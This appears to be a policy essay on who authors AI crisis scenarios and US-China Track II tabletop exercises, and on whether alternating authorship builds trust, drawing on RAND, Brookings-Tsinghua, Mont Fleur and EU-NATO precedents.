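The problem gets worse during play. Suppose an American playing China must decide whether to honour an agreement to pause. He cheats because he himself would never trust the other side's inspectors. The American team finds out and resumes the race. The after-action report then records that China cheated, though no Chinese person took part in the decision. Everyone in the room may find this convincing because they would all have reasoned the same way. Researchers can still learn about Americans from such a game, since officials in Washington will act on their picture of China even if it is wrong.

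People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a rival as so alien that its decisions need no explanation. In Ottawa, participants considered a future in which only one country controls a superintelligence. When that country was the United States, they worried about nuclear war and a military coup, but they also debated whether the technology might solve the world's problems. When it was China, they identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several participants reasoned that the United States was Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side.

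This contrast may partly reflect real differences between the two political systems, and it could also arise because different people discussed the two versions. We can't tell how much of the reaction came from the participants being Canadian without a group from another country, such as Brazil or China, considering the same pair.

There is somewhat better evidence that players' expertise and beliefs matter. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists behaved very differently from each other in the nuclear games of the 1950s. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. A participant in Ottawa said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". This is one person's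 impression, but it would be worth testing.

To test the effect of nationality, researchers could give the same Chinese role and opening to Chinese officials, American specialists on China, and American officials without that background. If the specialists played like the Chinese officials rather than like the other Americans, they could stand in for Chinese players when organisers have none.

### Specialists and outsiders

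One good reason to let specialists and insiders write scenarios is that they are more likely to get the technology right. In a scenario from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo foresaw AI models that reason in steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Insiders also have better access to information and people. OpenAI's staff know what its unreleased models can do, and having the Privy Council Office as co-host presumably helped CIGI get intelligence officials to attend. Companies can also respond to events faster. A company can rehearse an incident the week after it happens, whereas Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report cites a paper from February 2026, so it came out at least ten months after the workshop.

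But an author can know how AI works without knowing what a parliament or the Chinese leadership would accept. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. The group also estimates a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

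He is right that the story can't show that such a deal is achievable, but it can show how one might work if both governments wanted it. The writers still have to guess what Beijing would agree to, and a Chinese co-author could correct some of those guesses before they entered the plot.

Adding authors can also weaken a scenario. Each one may want to remove the event that embarrasses their own side, until no difficult decision is left. The writing can suffer too. Austin Chen, who approved the AI Futures Project's fundraising appeal on Manifund, thought that an early preview of *AI 2027* had "too many cooks in the kitchen". A sensible compromise is to leave the technical assumptions mostly to specialists and let people from other countries and professions help choose the opening event, the roles and the options. Those choices depend less on technical knowledge, and an author's own interests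 do the most damage there.

### What outsiders can check

Disclosing funders is the easiest remedy and worth doing, but it doesn't show readers which sentences a funder's interests affected. The AI Futures Project names one large funder and gives only a total for its private donors. The money it announced in September 2025 arrived after *AI 2027* came out, so it is more relevant to *AI 2040*. Authors should also disclose who did the writing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says that some of his text is in *AI 2040*, although he and the group decided not to list him as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss the plan freely with less of a public-relations problem for the group.

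Outside review catches mistakes, but it works less well when reviewers share the author's premises. The think tank CFG convened an independent group of experts for its AI scenarios and also exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* thanks Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the CFG scenarios, and Matt Chessen, a co-author of RAND's report on Two Moonshots, among its reviewers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both *AI 2027* and the CFG scenarios as examples of the genre. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, but it means that four apparently separate projects may agree partly because the same people have read one another's drafts. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the story both as a forecast and as speculative fiction from the intellectual world of the AI labs. A reviewer from that world might not notice the assumptions that a diplomat would question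 first. It would help if authors published the main objections they rejected as well as their reviewers' names.

Critics can challenge a scenario's assumptions more specifically when they are published. *AI 2027* came with five supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, the goals of AI systems, and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that these turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to debate, and adds that many people seem to have missed them. Readers also misunderstood the date in the title. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to say so. None of the supplements is mainly about how governments make decisions. A reader of *AI 2040* complained of a similar gap, pointing out that the authors never consider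 the American government simply taking over the AI companies.

Rival versions are the most promising remedy because they show readers what difference an author's choices made. The AI Futures Project pays $100 to anyone who finds an error and offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. David Abecassis, who gave early feedback on the original scenario, has written an alternative branch. But the group decides which entries are good enough, and it encourages people to branch off wherever they think its story first goes wrong. A branch keeps everything before that point, including the choice of whose decisions to follow. A Chinese or Korean author who started from scratch would test more of the original choices.

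## Scenario exercises between American and Chinese experts

For several years, American and Chinese experts have presented AI scenarios to one another, mostly in private, at unofficial meetings known as Track II dialogues (Track I refers to formal talks between governments). Track II participants speak for themselves, so they can try out an idea without committing their government to it.

Scenarios are useful in these talks because experts on both sides know their governments' positions by heart. They can answer a general question about autonomous weapons by reciting policy, but that is less help when they must advise a president an hour after such a weapon killed a foreign pilot. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who has designed scenarios for one of the dialogues, recalls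 that even simple hypotheticals got participants away from their scripts. Her group was unsure whether it was ready to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, but it included them in its first scenarios and found that it was ready.

### The official talks

The two governments have talked about AI far less often. They held their first official meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks then lapsed. In May 2026 Donald Trump visited Beijing and the two sides agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

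Shortly before Xi's return visit in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But in statements on 25 and 26 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

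The American and Chinese governments each published their own version of the deal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both. The Chinese passage refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither passage defines an incident. If an American company's AI agent were found on a Chinese hospital's servers, officials in each country would have to decide whether that warranted a call.

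According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he used both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" to describe what the agreement covered. A drone that shoots down another drone clearly falls under the first phrase but perhaps not the second, and experts can find such gaps by playing through a case.

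### The series that met in Thailand

A group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, while officials were meeting in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the series of meetings through American participants, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously. The article does not name the organisers.

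In earlier rounds, the group had tried what the former official calls a kind of tabletop role-play, with two countries named Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits a plane and kills its pilot, who is from the other country. The country that fired then tries to show that it did so by accident because an algorithm went wrong.

Participants quickly saw that this defence would fail. The official says nobody would believe it in a real incident between the United States and China. A government can prove that such a killing was an accident only if it has already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. This gave the group a reason to discuss details, although the official says the Chinese participants had preferred general principles.

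The series later covered the testing of military AI, and the Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise proposed standards. One difficult problem was how to investigate accidents, because neither country is likely to let the other lead the inquiry. Each would have to trust its rival to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it.

DefenseScoop doesn't report who wrote the role-play. The official's phrase "we quickly took them" from principles to practice suggests that Americans at least steered it, and its author seems to have wanted to persuade. A Chinese author might have started the story earlier and asked why the weapon was operating so close to another country's aircraft. The lesson that intent is hard to prove after an accident is still sound. But the article quotes no Chinese participant, so the claim that the exercise was a "big eye-opener" for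 the Chinese rests only on an American's impression.

Invented country names let participants discuss blame without accusing anyone present. They also remove decades of mutual suspicion from the scenario, and participants in this exercise reached the main lesson only by replacing the invented countries with the real ones.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing is much better documented. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, supports the dialogue.

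Both sides have written scenarios. Schneider says that sometimes the Americans presented them and sometimes the Chinese did. The subjects included accidents with AI-enabled weapons, disinformation, and the connection between AI and the use of nuclear weapons. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert who took part in the games, thanked Schneider and Chinese colleagues for supplying cases.

In the scenarios she wrote herself, Schneider left the countries unnamed and made sure that the accident could have been either side's. When the group met in person, it moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Mixed teams suit a dialogue meant to identify dangers both countries share. They are less useful for studying how a crisis would unfold, because they remove the separate centres of decision that Schelling thought essential to a game. For example, a half-American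 team can't show how a Chinese team would read an ambiguous radar track.

The subjects that the two sides proposed also showed Schneider where each saw the biggest dangers. She doesn't say how they differed, but the difference may have involved AGI. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who moderated the webinar, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Lu doubted that current methods lead to it, while Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's centre, said that Chinese experts were debating the question fiercely. An author who shared Lu's view would be unlikely to open a scenario the way *AI 2027* does.

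Besides taking part in scenarios, each side wrote its own memos on the same subjects and circulated them before the early rounds. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos about how AI fails were among the most valuable. If Americans believe the Chinese military doesn't know how badly its AI could fail, they have an excuse to cut corners and deploy their own systems quickly, and vice versa. A memo from the other side describing these failures makes that excuse harder to use.

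The American and Chinese experts also published separate definitions of AI terms. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains only the American ones. The Americans call a risk catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The opening attack in Robot Insurgency, which kills 26 people, would fall far short of the first threshold. If a Chinese author called an attack of that size "catastrophic", American players might expect one that harmed millions of times as many people.

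Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its members wanted to understand why their definitions differed as well as agree on them. Her example was "meaningful human control". For the Americans, this requires trained operators who make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have a properly tested weapon. The agreement that Bessent described in November requires human involvement and other safeguards, but AsiaOne doesn't report what those safeguards are, and a tired officer could meet the requirement for human involvement by pressing a button.

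Members of the dialogue have also published papers in which each author signs only their own section. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson suggests several ways for the two countries to decide which AI dangers to deal with first, and American and Chinese colleagues reply. One way is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of military AI could cause a crisis. Sisson admits that nobody can foresee them all, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua raises the same objection. The count also depends on who writes the list. Someone who lists ten variations on a drone-swarm accident and only one on a faulty early-warning system would make swarms look ten times as urgent.

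Sisson traces crises to technical failures and to governments' use of military AI. Xiao's paper in the same set adds American export controls and investment screening, and how Beijing views them. An American scenario about a malfunctioning drone could easily omit these, though they would affect whether Chinese officials believed an American apology. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* also pairs an American author with a Chinese one.

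### The Institute for Security and Technology in China

In April 2026, three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes talks at two forums and private conversations with researchers, officials and company representatives. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology presented the institute's method for spotting early warning signs, which borrows from intelligence work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network drew on Western and Confucian thought to argue for restraint, and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained technical ways to monitor AI systems.

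The three wrote their own material and say they made "the American case". Their account mentions no scenario exercise. The institute could have adapted its 2025 exercise on loss of control, in which some players represented China. Giving those roles to Chinese experts would remove the risk that American players project their own thinking onto China.

### Five ways to divide the writing

Two countries that want to play a scenario together can divide the writing in at least five ways.

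| Arrangement | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side writes | One country's team chooses the facts, the roles and what players don't know | Quick to produce, with a coherent story | The other side may reject the premise, or play along without believing it |
| A neutral third party writes | An author from neither country prepares the scenario | Neither government's story comes first | The author may know neither system well |
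| Joint authorship | The parties draft one scenario together and all must accept it | Players have less reason to dispute the facts | Slow, and each side can veto the event that embarrasses it |
| Parallel authorship | Each party writes its own version on the same subject, and the parties compare them | Shows differences that a compromise would hide | Leaves players without a common scenario |
| Alternating authorship | The parties take turns writing the scenario that all of them then play | Each side has to play through the other's fears | Each scenario still has one side's bias |

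The Brookings and Tsinghua scenarios are the only documented case of alternating authorship among these dialogues. Schneider's account supports the claim that alternating helps each side learn what the other fears. It is harder to establish whether it also builds trust. She doesn't say how many scenarios each side wrote, and a dialogue in which Americans wrote nine out of ten would also count as going back and forth.

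The memos and the two glossaries are examples of parallel authorship. The replies to Sisson come close, but her paper set the framework, so an American chose it. Only one side wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's presentations. The same may be true of the role-play from the Thailand series, but its author is unknown.

None of the documented scenarios had a neutral author. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommend meeting in a fairly neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland and inviting people from other countries. Organisers who do this still have to decide who writes the scenario. A Singaporean author would be less likely to portray either the US or China as the villain, but Singapore has its own interests in trade and AI.

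Joint authorship is missing too, although participants in the Thailand series drafted shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Xiao recalled at the Brookings webinar that five nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. She found this encouraging, but a scenario that took even a year to negotiate would be out of date because AI changes so quickly.

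A mixed arrangement could avoid some of these problems. The two sides might agree on a single page of opening facts, which is much less to negotiate than a whole scenario, and then each write two injects that the other side doesn't see before play. Neither side could then veto an awkward event. A facilitator from a third country could check the injects for insults and technical mistakes.

### A Chinese proposal

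In an article of 12 May 2026, Xiao, who had taken part in the Brookings dialogue from the beginning, called for cooperation with the United States on narrow issues where both sides clearly share a risk. Her examples, as summarised in the newsletter, included "joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI-related risks". This was an expert's suggestion, not an offer from Beijing, as Tsinghua's centre is not a government body. Sun Chenghao had separately suggested "joint crisis simulations" in his reply to Sisson, to make each side's behaviour more transparent and reduce suspicion.

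The terms "joint exercise" and "parallel exercise" leave open who would write the scenario. In a joint exercise, Americans and Chinese would presumably play together. A parallel exercise could mean that both countries play the same scenario at home and then compare results, or that each country also writes its own scenario. Players could speak more freely if they played separately, since no one from the other country would be watching, but each side could edit its report before sharing it.

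Other Chinese experts might reject a scenario that Americans wrote without them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom the newsletter also summarises, wants cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She was writing about risk assessment and technology reviews, but officials who object to an American definition of risk will probably also object to a crisis scenario based on it.

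The new incident channel would be a good subject for a first exercise. Each side could list the events that would make it call the other, and players could then work through a case that appears on only one list. An inject might be a call in which the voice could be fake. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who has led the American delegation to the Brookings dialogue, has proposed that the two countries agree on ways to verify voices and texts and promise not to use AI to imitate each other's communications.

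### Risks and the organisers' replies

Participants could leak knowledge about how to build more powerful AI. Guest and colleagues fear that such leaks would speed up the leading developers, spread dangerous knowledge to more developers, and lead companies to stop letting their staff attend. They advise organisers to rule out technical specifics, choose participants who will respect that rule, and keep to conceptual questions. This is harder with a scenario than with a seminar because the scenario's author has to specify what the AI can do. If a researcher at an American lab writes that an agent evades a particular defence, Chinese readers will wonder whether the researcher has seen it happen. Scenario authors can reduce this risk by taking every capability from published tests and citing them.

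Guest and colleagues also suggest avoiding military uses of AI, since people tend to treat national security as zero-sum. The Brookings dialogue and the Thailand series both discussed military uses. Their experience suggests that former officials and security specialists can manage these subjects if they keep meeting. It is weaker evidence about the groups Guest and colleagues had in mind, which are mainly technical researchers discussing AI that escapes human control.

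Spying is a more obvious worry. The former official in the Thailand series assumes that somebody at every meeting is there to collect information on the Americans, and doesn't mind. The official told DefenseScoop that the Americans want their message to reach Beijing, and an intelligence report gets it there faster. That reasoning only covers what the Americans have decided to say. A game also reveals things that players never meant to share, such as which threat made them back down or how long they argued before answering an ultimatum. Fictional countries and mixed teams offer some protection, because they make it harder to tell whose habits a decision reflects.

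Participants may also stick to their government's line even when playing a role. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants do, which may limit what they can say. They note that Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash conferences, Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons and other dangers. Organisers mainly respond by keeping the discussions private and being patient. Meserole says the Brookings dialogue published nothing for its first few years, and he considers dinners and side conversations remarkably important for building trust.

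Participants are sometimes candid. In the Thailand series, a Chinese official once suggested a 75 per cent safety level for weapons, and when the Americans protested, he asked whether the cost was "one dead American". He may have been joking, but the remark was certainly not prepared. Agreement is harder to interpret. Lu remembers that almost everyone in the Brookings games insisted on keeping humans in control of AI. The scenarios may have persuaded them, but both governments had publicly endorsed the same principle for nuclear weapons by the time Lu gave this account, and people repeating an official position would have sounded much the same. Organisers would learn more from a scenario in which players lose something by keeping a human in control, such as a ship that sinks because its crew waited for approval.

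The experts may also have no influence on policymakers, although the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and intended to report back. One participant believes that without Track II talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, attributed progress on human control of nuclear weapons to the publication of the glossary. People who take part in such talks, or pay for them, have reason to think well of them, and these two offered little evidence beyond the order of events. The two presidents could have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons because neither wanted a machine to start a war. The claim about the agenda is easier to believe, since officials are more likely to propose a complicated subject to their leaders after people they know have explained it.

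Experts can even lose influence by attending. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of improper dealings with an adversary, or that officials may see the talks as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. Inviting people from other countries could make the meeting look less like a private channel between rivals. It would also make it easier to find someone neither American nor Chinese to write the next scenario.

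## Whether taking turns as author builds trust and ownership

No published study appears to have tested whether rival delegations trust each other more, or care more about the results, when they take turns writing the scenario. The experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue took turns presenting scenarios, but they have not published any measure of trust before and after. The case for taking turns therefore rests on argument and on evidence from partly similar practices.

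### Kinds of trust and ownership

Trust can apply to a scenario, a person or a government. A Chinese player may decide that an American scenario was fair and still distrust her American counterpart. After years of informal contact, she may come to trust that person but think no better of the US government. Ownership can also be personal or institutional, since a participant can be proud of a report that her ministry never reads.

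| | What it means | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the exercise | Players think the facts are fair and the judging is honest | They argue about what to do instead of disputing the premise |
| Trust in the other delegation | Players think these particular people are honest and keep confidences | They volunteer an awkward fact |
| Trust between governments | Each state relies on the other's word when a mistake would be costly | A government drops a precaution after receiving an assurance |
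| Personal ownership | A participant regards the results as partly her own work | She defends the report when colleagues attack it |
| Institutional use | A ministry, army or company is willing to act on the results | It rewrites a procedure |

Success in one row doesn't guarantee success in the next. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that the Americans who attend unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress work in largely separate professional worlds. Chinese research institutions are closer to the state, which gives their findings an easier route into policy but also makes Western colleagues wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving his own opinion.

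High trust in an exercise isn't always a good sign. Organisers can get high fairness ratings by writing a scenario so harmless that nobody has to make a difficult decision.

### The argument for taking turns

The argument for taking turns as author is that people discount an exercise's results when a rival has chosen the facts, roles and options that players start from. The author makes those choices, so taking turns shares control over them. Each side will then discount the results less, and each will have written something that it wants to defend.

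Authors have a lot of control, as the three openings for the South Korean data theft showed, but they share it with other people. A host may choose the facilitator, a funder can turn down a subject, and whoever drafts the after-action report decides what to call a finding. If two delegations take turns writing scenarios but one of them runs all the sessions and drafts all the reports, they don't have equal control.

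There is good evidence that people discount a rival's ideas, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. In the 1980s, Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked people in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When told the plan was Ronald Reagan's, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, but only 44 per cent did when told it was Mikhail Gorbachev's. The respondents were passers-by judging a treaty rather than specialists judging a game. The effect may also be smaller for a scenario, which only requires people to think, than for a treaty, which requires a country to give something up.

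The weakest step in the argument is the claim that each side will discount the results less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each delegation accepts 80 per cent of the findings from scenarios it wrote and 40 per cent of those from scenarios its rival wrote. If the Americans write both scenarios, they accept 80 per cent of the findings and the Chinese accept 40 per cent, an average of 60. If each side writes one, each accepts 60 per cent overall, so taking turns spreads the discounting evenly but does not reduce it.

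Suspicion falls only if taking a turn as author makes people fairer to the scenario they didn't write, so that the 40 per cent rises to, say, 55. This could well happen, because someone who has just struggled to fit a crisis onto two pages knows that an omission can be innocent. But an author who remembers slanting his own scenario will probably look harder for a slant in his rival's.

People tend to value things they have made. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the *IKEA effect* after experiments in which people bid 78 cents for a plain storage box they had assembled, against 48 cents for an identical one that came ready-made. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were building or had to take it apart again. Writers would probably feel similarly about a scenario, and might lose interest if the other side blocked it a week before play. But most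 participants are not writers. In a delegation of twenty, perhaps three people draft the text, so by this argument the other seventeen have much less reason to feel that the scenario is theirs.

### Objections and replies

When two sides take turns writing scenarios, the set can still be unfair because both may leave out the same thing. If an American author leaves out export controls and a Chinese author leaves out model theft, players can notice both gaps by comparing the texts, but they are much less likely to notice something missing from both. For example, neither side has much reason to write a scenario in which the United States and China settle an incident between themselves and leave a smaller country with the damage. The organisers could let an author from such a country write every third scenario.

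Delegations can also use their turns to get even. If the Americans write the first scenario about a Chinese theft, the Chinese delegation may respond with one about an American cyberattack, and by the fourth round each side may be writing scenarios mainly to accuse the other. The organisers can prevent some of this by collecting both sides' finished drafts before anyone plays the first one.

Each delegation may defend only the scenario it wrote, so that the series ends with two reports for two audiences. The organisers could ask each delegation to present the findings from the session the other wrote. Delegates might not believe the findings they present, but they would have to read them carefully.

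Official clearance can remove much of what makes a scenario interesting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021), Congress has barred the defence secretary from authorising contact with China's military that inappropriately exposes it to any of 12 areas, including nuclear operations and surveillance. If an American officer drafted a scenario about AI in a nuclear warning system, lawyers might cut almost all of it. Unofficial authors can write more freely, especially if they use incidents that newspapers have already reported. But no institution has approved their work, so none has committed itself to using the results.

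Another worry is that a scenario reveals what its author fears. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing thinks about AI's dangers to the regime and the Party as well as to international security. A Chinese author might consider a scenario about a chatbot spreading rumours during a leadership crisis, then decide not to show Americans what would alarm Beijing most. The usual reply is that learning the other side's fears is much of the point, and that taking turns makes the exposure mutual. This is a convincing reason to share dangers that both sides want to avoid, such as a misread accident, but a poor reason to describe a weakness that the other side could exploit.

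Researchers also complain that different scenarios are hard to compare. If players share information in the American scenario but refuse to in the Chinese one, the cause could be the author, the subject or fatigue on the second day. Organisers can reduce this problem by putting the same decisions into both scenarios, but each author then has less control over the framing.

### When restraint pays

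The prospect of the rival's next turn would keep an author honest only if he gave that turn enough weight. Suppose, for illustration, that an author gains 3 points now by slanting a scenario, because the report will support his government's policy, and loses 5 when the rival slants its own scenario in return. If *w* is the weight he gives the next turn compared with the present one, slanting is worth 3 − 5*w* and restraint is worth nothing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *w* exceeds 0.6.

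The weight depends on how much the author cares about the future and how likely the next turn is. If he values next year's result at 0.9 of this year's, the chance that the next session takes place must be above about 67 per cent (0.6 / 0.9). American and Chinese organisers can't always count on the next session taking place. The Washington Times (2023) quotes a Pentagon report as saying that in 2022 China's military "largely denied, canceled and ignored" recurring exchanges. Unofficial talks such as the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue have been steadier, but private funders can also lose interest.

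If everyone knows which turn is the last, its author can slant it and take the 3 points without fear of retaliation. The author before him knows this will happen whatever he does, so he has no reason to hold back either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first turn. Real people are less calculating than this. Some will write fairly because they care about their reputation, and others will retaliate out of anger even when it gains them nothing. Still, organisers would do better not to announce a final round. They could roll a die after each session and stop on a one, which leaves an 83 per cent chance of another session.

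Checking the scenarios for errors doesn't necessarily change the threshold. If reviewers remove two-thirds of every slant, the author's gain falls from 3 to 1, but the rival's retaliation shrinks in proportion, from 5 to about 1.7, so the threshold stays at 0.6. The check is still worthwhile because it reduces the damage a slanted scenario does. The calculation assumes that the rival can recognise a slant. If the rival mistakes an honest error for one, it will punish an author who didn't slant the scenario.

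### Writing one scenario together

Joint authorship should create more shared ownership, since each side has accepted every sentence. The usual worry is that the scenario will be bland.

In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 South Africans from across the political spectrum wrote four short stories about the country's next ten years at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Cape Town. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, facilitated the work. In one story, a popular new government spends too much too quickly and the economy crashes. Members of the African National Congress, the party most likely to form that government, helped write this warning. One of them, Trevor Manuel, later became finance minister.

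People who admire the project often credit it with making the party more cautious about spending. It is hard to tell whether it did, because business leaders and foreign lenders were urging the same caution, and there was no similar group without the scenarios for comparison. The scenario writers were also all going to live in the same country, which gave them a reason to be frank that Americans and Chinese lack. The case shows that opponents can write a pointed scenario together, but it doesn't compare writing together with taking turns.

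Researchers who practise *participatory modelling* work in a similar way. For example, they might build a computer model of a river with the farmers and officials who share its water. They often report that people understand and accept a model better after helping to build it, but many of these reports rely on what participants say afterwards and have no comparison group. Farmers can also check the model against the river, which isn't possible with a scenario about a future AI crisis. The method may be most useful for the technical assumptions behind a scenario, which people from both sides could test together.

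American and Chinese experts have tried writing together about crises in general. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) draws on a draft report that scholars from both countries wrote together, and on crisis simulations from the same project. It recommends guidelines and a manual that both governments would agree on. Two years later, the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* offered a manual for American decision-makers, but it still listed jointly endorsed guidelines among the steps the two countries should take. The governments had not adopted the scholars' joint work.

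The same manual draws on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants. Swaine and Iain Johnston of Harvard led the American side, with money from the Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command, and a Beijing foundation connected with China's military led the Chinese side. Both sides tended to see their own country as restrained and blameless and the other as aggressive. The Chinese focused more on who was to blame and drew on history, while the Americans treated each crisis as a new problem to solve. An American author would therefore probably start a scenario on the day of the accident, while a Chinese author might start years earlier.

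The project is good evidence that experts from rival countries can keep simulating crises together and learn how the other side reasons. The evidence on trust between governments is discouraging. The manual says that neither government has put adequate measures in place to avoid or manage a crisis, partly because of a lack of trust. Relations might have been worse without the simulations, but there is no way to check.

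Israeli and Palestinian teachers chose parallel authorship for a history textbook. Each group wrote its own account of the same events, and the book printed the two side by side, with blank space between them for pupils' notes. This let the teachers keep sharp disagreements that a single agreed text would have lost. But their personal ownership of the book did not lead either education ministry to adopt it for general use. Institutions could easily decline to use a pair of scenarios that blame opposite governments, too.

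### Exercises in which the lead or the host changed

The European Union and NATO have come closest to a formal system of alternating authorship. The Council of the European Union's *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) for the EU PACE17 Parallel and Coordinated Exercise* (2017) state that NATO would lead in 2017 and the EU in 2018. Each organisation set its own aims, and the one not leading drew elements from the leader's exercise. Each was to identify its own lessons and share its recommendations as far as possible.

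Secrecy complicated NATO's turn. NATO had classified its scenario, even the invented news reports, so the EU wrote separate storylines about a cyberattack and oil shipping companies. EU staff played these for a week. The organisers then fed the outcome into NATO's exercise, and for another week both staffs responded to the same events. Countries that belonged to both organisations had to avoid mentioning NATO's scenario during the EU's part. After the EU's turn, the Council of the European Union's *EU HEX ML 18 (PACE) Final Exercise Report (FER) on EU-NATO interaction* (2019) provided for sending NATO a report on how the two had worked together, citing "inclusiveness and reciprocity".

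The arrangement shows that two institutions can take turns leading, and that the other can still contribute part of the story. It offers little evidence about suspicion between rivals, because most EU countries were also in NATO. The stated aims were to improve cooperation and test procedures, not to raise trust. Secrecy would be a much bigger problem between Washington and Beijing. If allies couldn't show one another a whole scenario without security clearances, rivals would have to base theirs on public information.

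NATO and Russia, a harder case, held five computer-assisted exercises on missile defence between 2004 and 2012. According to the Arms Control Association, nearly 60 people from Russia and nine NATO members tested jointly developed procedures in the first exercise, in Colorado Springs. NATO (2008) lists the Netherlands, Moscow and Germany as the next three hosts. Although the host changed, the two sides developed the working concept together.

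The fifth exercise took place in Germany in March 2012. NATO (2012) said it aimed to develop and assess options for missile defence in Europe. The Russian news agency TASS reported that it compared three arrangements: two independent systems, two systems that shared information but kept separate control of their weapons, and one fully integrated system. General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of Russia's general staff, said everyone involved had confirmed that the integrated system worked best. Inside Defense, citing the summary of a draft after-action report, likewise wrote that the defences did better when the two sides coordinated them from a single command centre. Makarov also said that Russia had persuaded NATO to base the simulation on Russian proposals, for example by setting it in Europe instead of a hypothetical third country.

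Makarov's reaction fits the claim that people defend results they helped to frame. But the result also supported the joint shield that Moscow had wanted for more than a year, so he might have praised it whoever had set the terms. In a speech the following week, NATO (2012) also called the exercise very successful, and used it to argue for its existing policy of two separate systems that would exchange information. Zyga (2012) recounts in *NATO−Russia Relations and Missile Defense* that the alliance had rejected the Russian plan in June 2011. She concluded that a joint system wasn't viable, mainly because the two sides didn't trust each other enough.

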